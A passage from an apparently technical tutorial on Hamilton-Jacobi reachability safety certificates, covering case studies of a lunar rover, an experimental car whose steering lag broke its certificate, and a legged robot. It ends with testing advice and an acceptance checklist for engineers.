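The second test was a simulated lunar rover driving at 1 m/s around obstacles. In the dark, its position error could grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Turning on the headlights reset both errors to zero but used a lot of energy. The team verified a planning controller stored on a grid and a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had larger unsafe sets, partly because it imitated the planner imperfectly and partly because the limits calculated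 for its output were loose. Calculating these limits took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took 20 seconds.

They then calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before it might enter a state that was unsafe even with the lights on. A lighting rule based on these times used the lights only when necessary and kept the rover safe when it started from the states that had earlier led to collisions.

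Finally, they compared their grid-based method with NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses the possible states in geometric sets. NNV's unsafe sets were 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because the error of each enclosure carried over to the next. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 seconds on a graphics card. However, a grid solution can make the unsafe set too large or too small, whereas a set-based tool aims for a guaranteed enclosure.

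### A car that left its certified set

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018) describes a certificate that failed on a full-scale experimental car. The car had to swap lanes with a human-driven car that might swerve into it. For safety, the other car was either virtual or a one-tenth-scale model. The safe set came from a model with seven state variables, and V was the smallest distance, in metres, that would separate the cars if the other driver tried to cause a collision.

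V fell below zero in every experiment and simulation, even with a controller that switched to the best avoidance action. In one comparison, it dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. In the model, the other driver could then have forced a 30 cm overlap. No collision was reported, but under the certificate V should have stayed above zero.

They traced the failure to the steering. In the model, the steering angle could jump to any value, but the real car took about a second to turn its wheels from one limit to the other. At 8 m/s, it travelled about 8 m in that time. The cart would have a similar problem if its brakes took half a second to build up steadily from zero to full force. It would then need 7.15 m to stop from 4 m/s with W = 0.6.

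A larger safety buffer did not solve the problem. The cars started side by side with V at about 0.5, so any buffer large enough to allow for the steering would have pushed the car out of its lane from the start. Adding the steering angle and the other car's turn rate as state variables would have corrected the model, but the existing grid already took 16 hours to compute.

The grid may also have contributed, since its points were 2.5 m apart lengthwise and 0.83 m apart sideways, both much more than the 30 cm shortfall. Simulating the car with instant steering would have helped separate the causes, because if V still fell below zero, the steering limit could not be the whole explanation. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the study, calls the method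 exact but adds in a footnote that its precision depends on the grid and the time step.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) found a similar mismatch with a four-legged robot. They computed a set of states from which the robot could reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a model with four continuous state variables and disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s. They then tested the plan in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that also modelled the legs. At a disturbance level of 0.4 m/s, 99 of 100 runs reached the goal, but only 81% of those avoided every obstacle.

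Borquez and colleagues explain that the legs did not follow the planned motion exactly, and that this error plus the added disturbance could exceed 0.5 m/s. The overlaps with obstacles averaged about 5 cm at their deepest, which was within the error they expected from a grid with 10 cm spacing. They write the disturbance level as σ, and if σ was the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the disturbance alone would exceed 0.5 m/s in any one direction 21% of the time. On the real robot, 20 runs with slippery ground and deliberate pushes produced no collisions, but at 95% confidence the collision rate could still be as high as 14%.

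### What tests can add to a proof

The most useful first test is to simulate the model that the certificate assumes. If the proof and the code are correct, no allowed disturbance can cause a failure in that simulation, so a single failure means one of them is wrong. Random disturbances are enough to catch a gross mistake. For example, if a sign error made the worst push help the brakes, the program would accept 3.08 m as a safe distance from the wall for the cart at 4 m/s, and the cart would hit the wall from there even without a push.

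Catching smaller mistakes requires an adversarial test. If someone typed W = 0.5 instead of 0.6, the program would require 5.33 m to stop. With the independent gusts of the earlier example, the cart would almost never need more than 4.2 m, so random tests would pass. But a steady push of 0.6 m/s² would drive the cart into the wall at 1.0 m/s.

Running more random simulations doesn't necessarily reveal more unsafe states. For the lunar rover, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from every grid state with random estimation errors. The results had settled after a tenth of the runs, but the simulations still missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi computation found.

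The gradient of the value function V gives the worst disturbance at each state, so V can be used to construct the adversary. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses reachability in this way to find failures of controllers that rely on camera images. An engineer should also run a search that does not use V, because an error in V can make this adversary choose the wrong disturbance.

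In a richer simulator or on hardware, a failure can also show that the model is wrong, as it did for the car. Passing these tests makes the model more credible but does not extend the certificate. A cart certified for W = 0.6 might pass 1,000 tests with random gusts of up to 0.8 m/s², but a steady push of that size could still drive it into the wall, as in the first section. To cover that push, the engineer has to recompute the safe set.

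### Acceptance checklist

1. Confirm that the certificate states all seven items in the table at the start of this section. Send it back if any is missing.
2. Compare the constraint set and the horizon with the task, including how the engineer measured distances and what counts as a failure.
3. Compare the model with measurements of the real machine, especially how fast the brakes, motors or steering respond.
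4. Compare the disturbance set with recordings from the places where the system will operate, and work out its coverage for a whole run.
5. Obtain a proven bound on the numerical error and accept only states whose value is at least that large. A proof that the computed function is a sub-solution also suffices.
6. Add a margin for the control period, the actuator delay and the state error, all at their worst together. For the cart with 0.1 s between checks and no brake delay, this raises 5.71 m to 7.41 m.
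7. Check that the remaining safe set leaves enough room for the task. If it doesn't, improve the sensors, the control rate or the model before reducing any margin.
8. Simulate the certificate's own model from states just inside the reduced boundary, with the worst disturbance, delay and state error. Reject the certificate if any run fails.
9. Repeat the tests in a richer simulator and then on hardware, starting well inside the set. If V falls under the safe control by more than the margins allow, find the wrong entry and recompute the set.
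10. Turn on the online monitor, and list the changes that would end the approval, such as a heavier load, worn brakes, a new floor or a slower computer.
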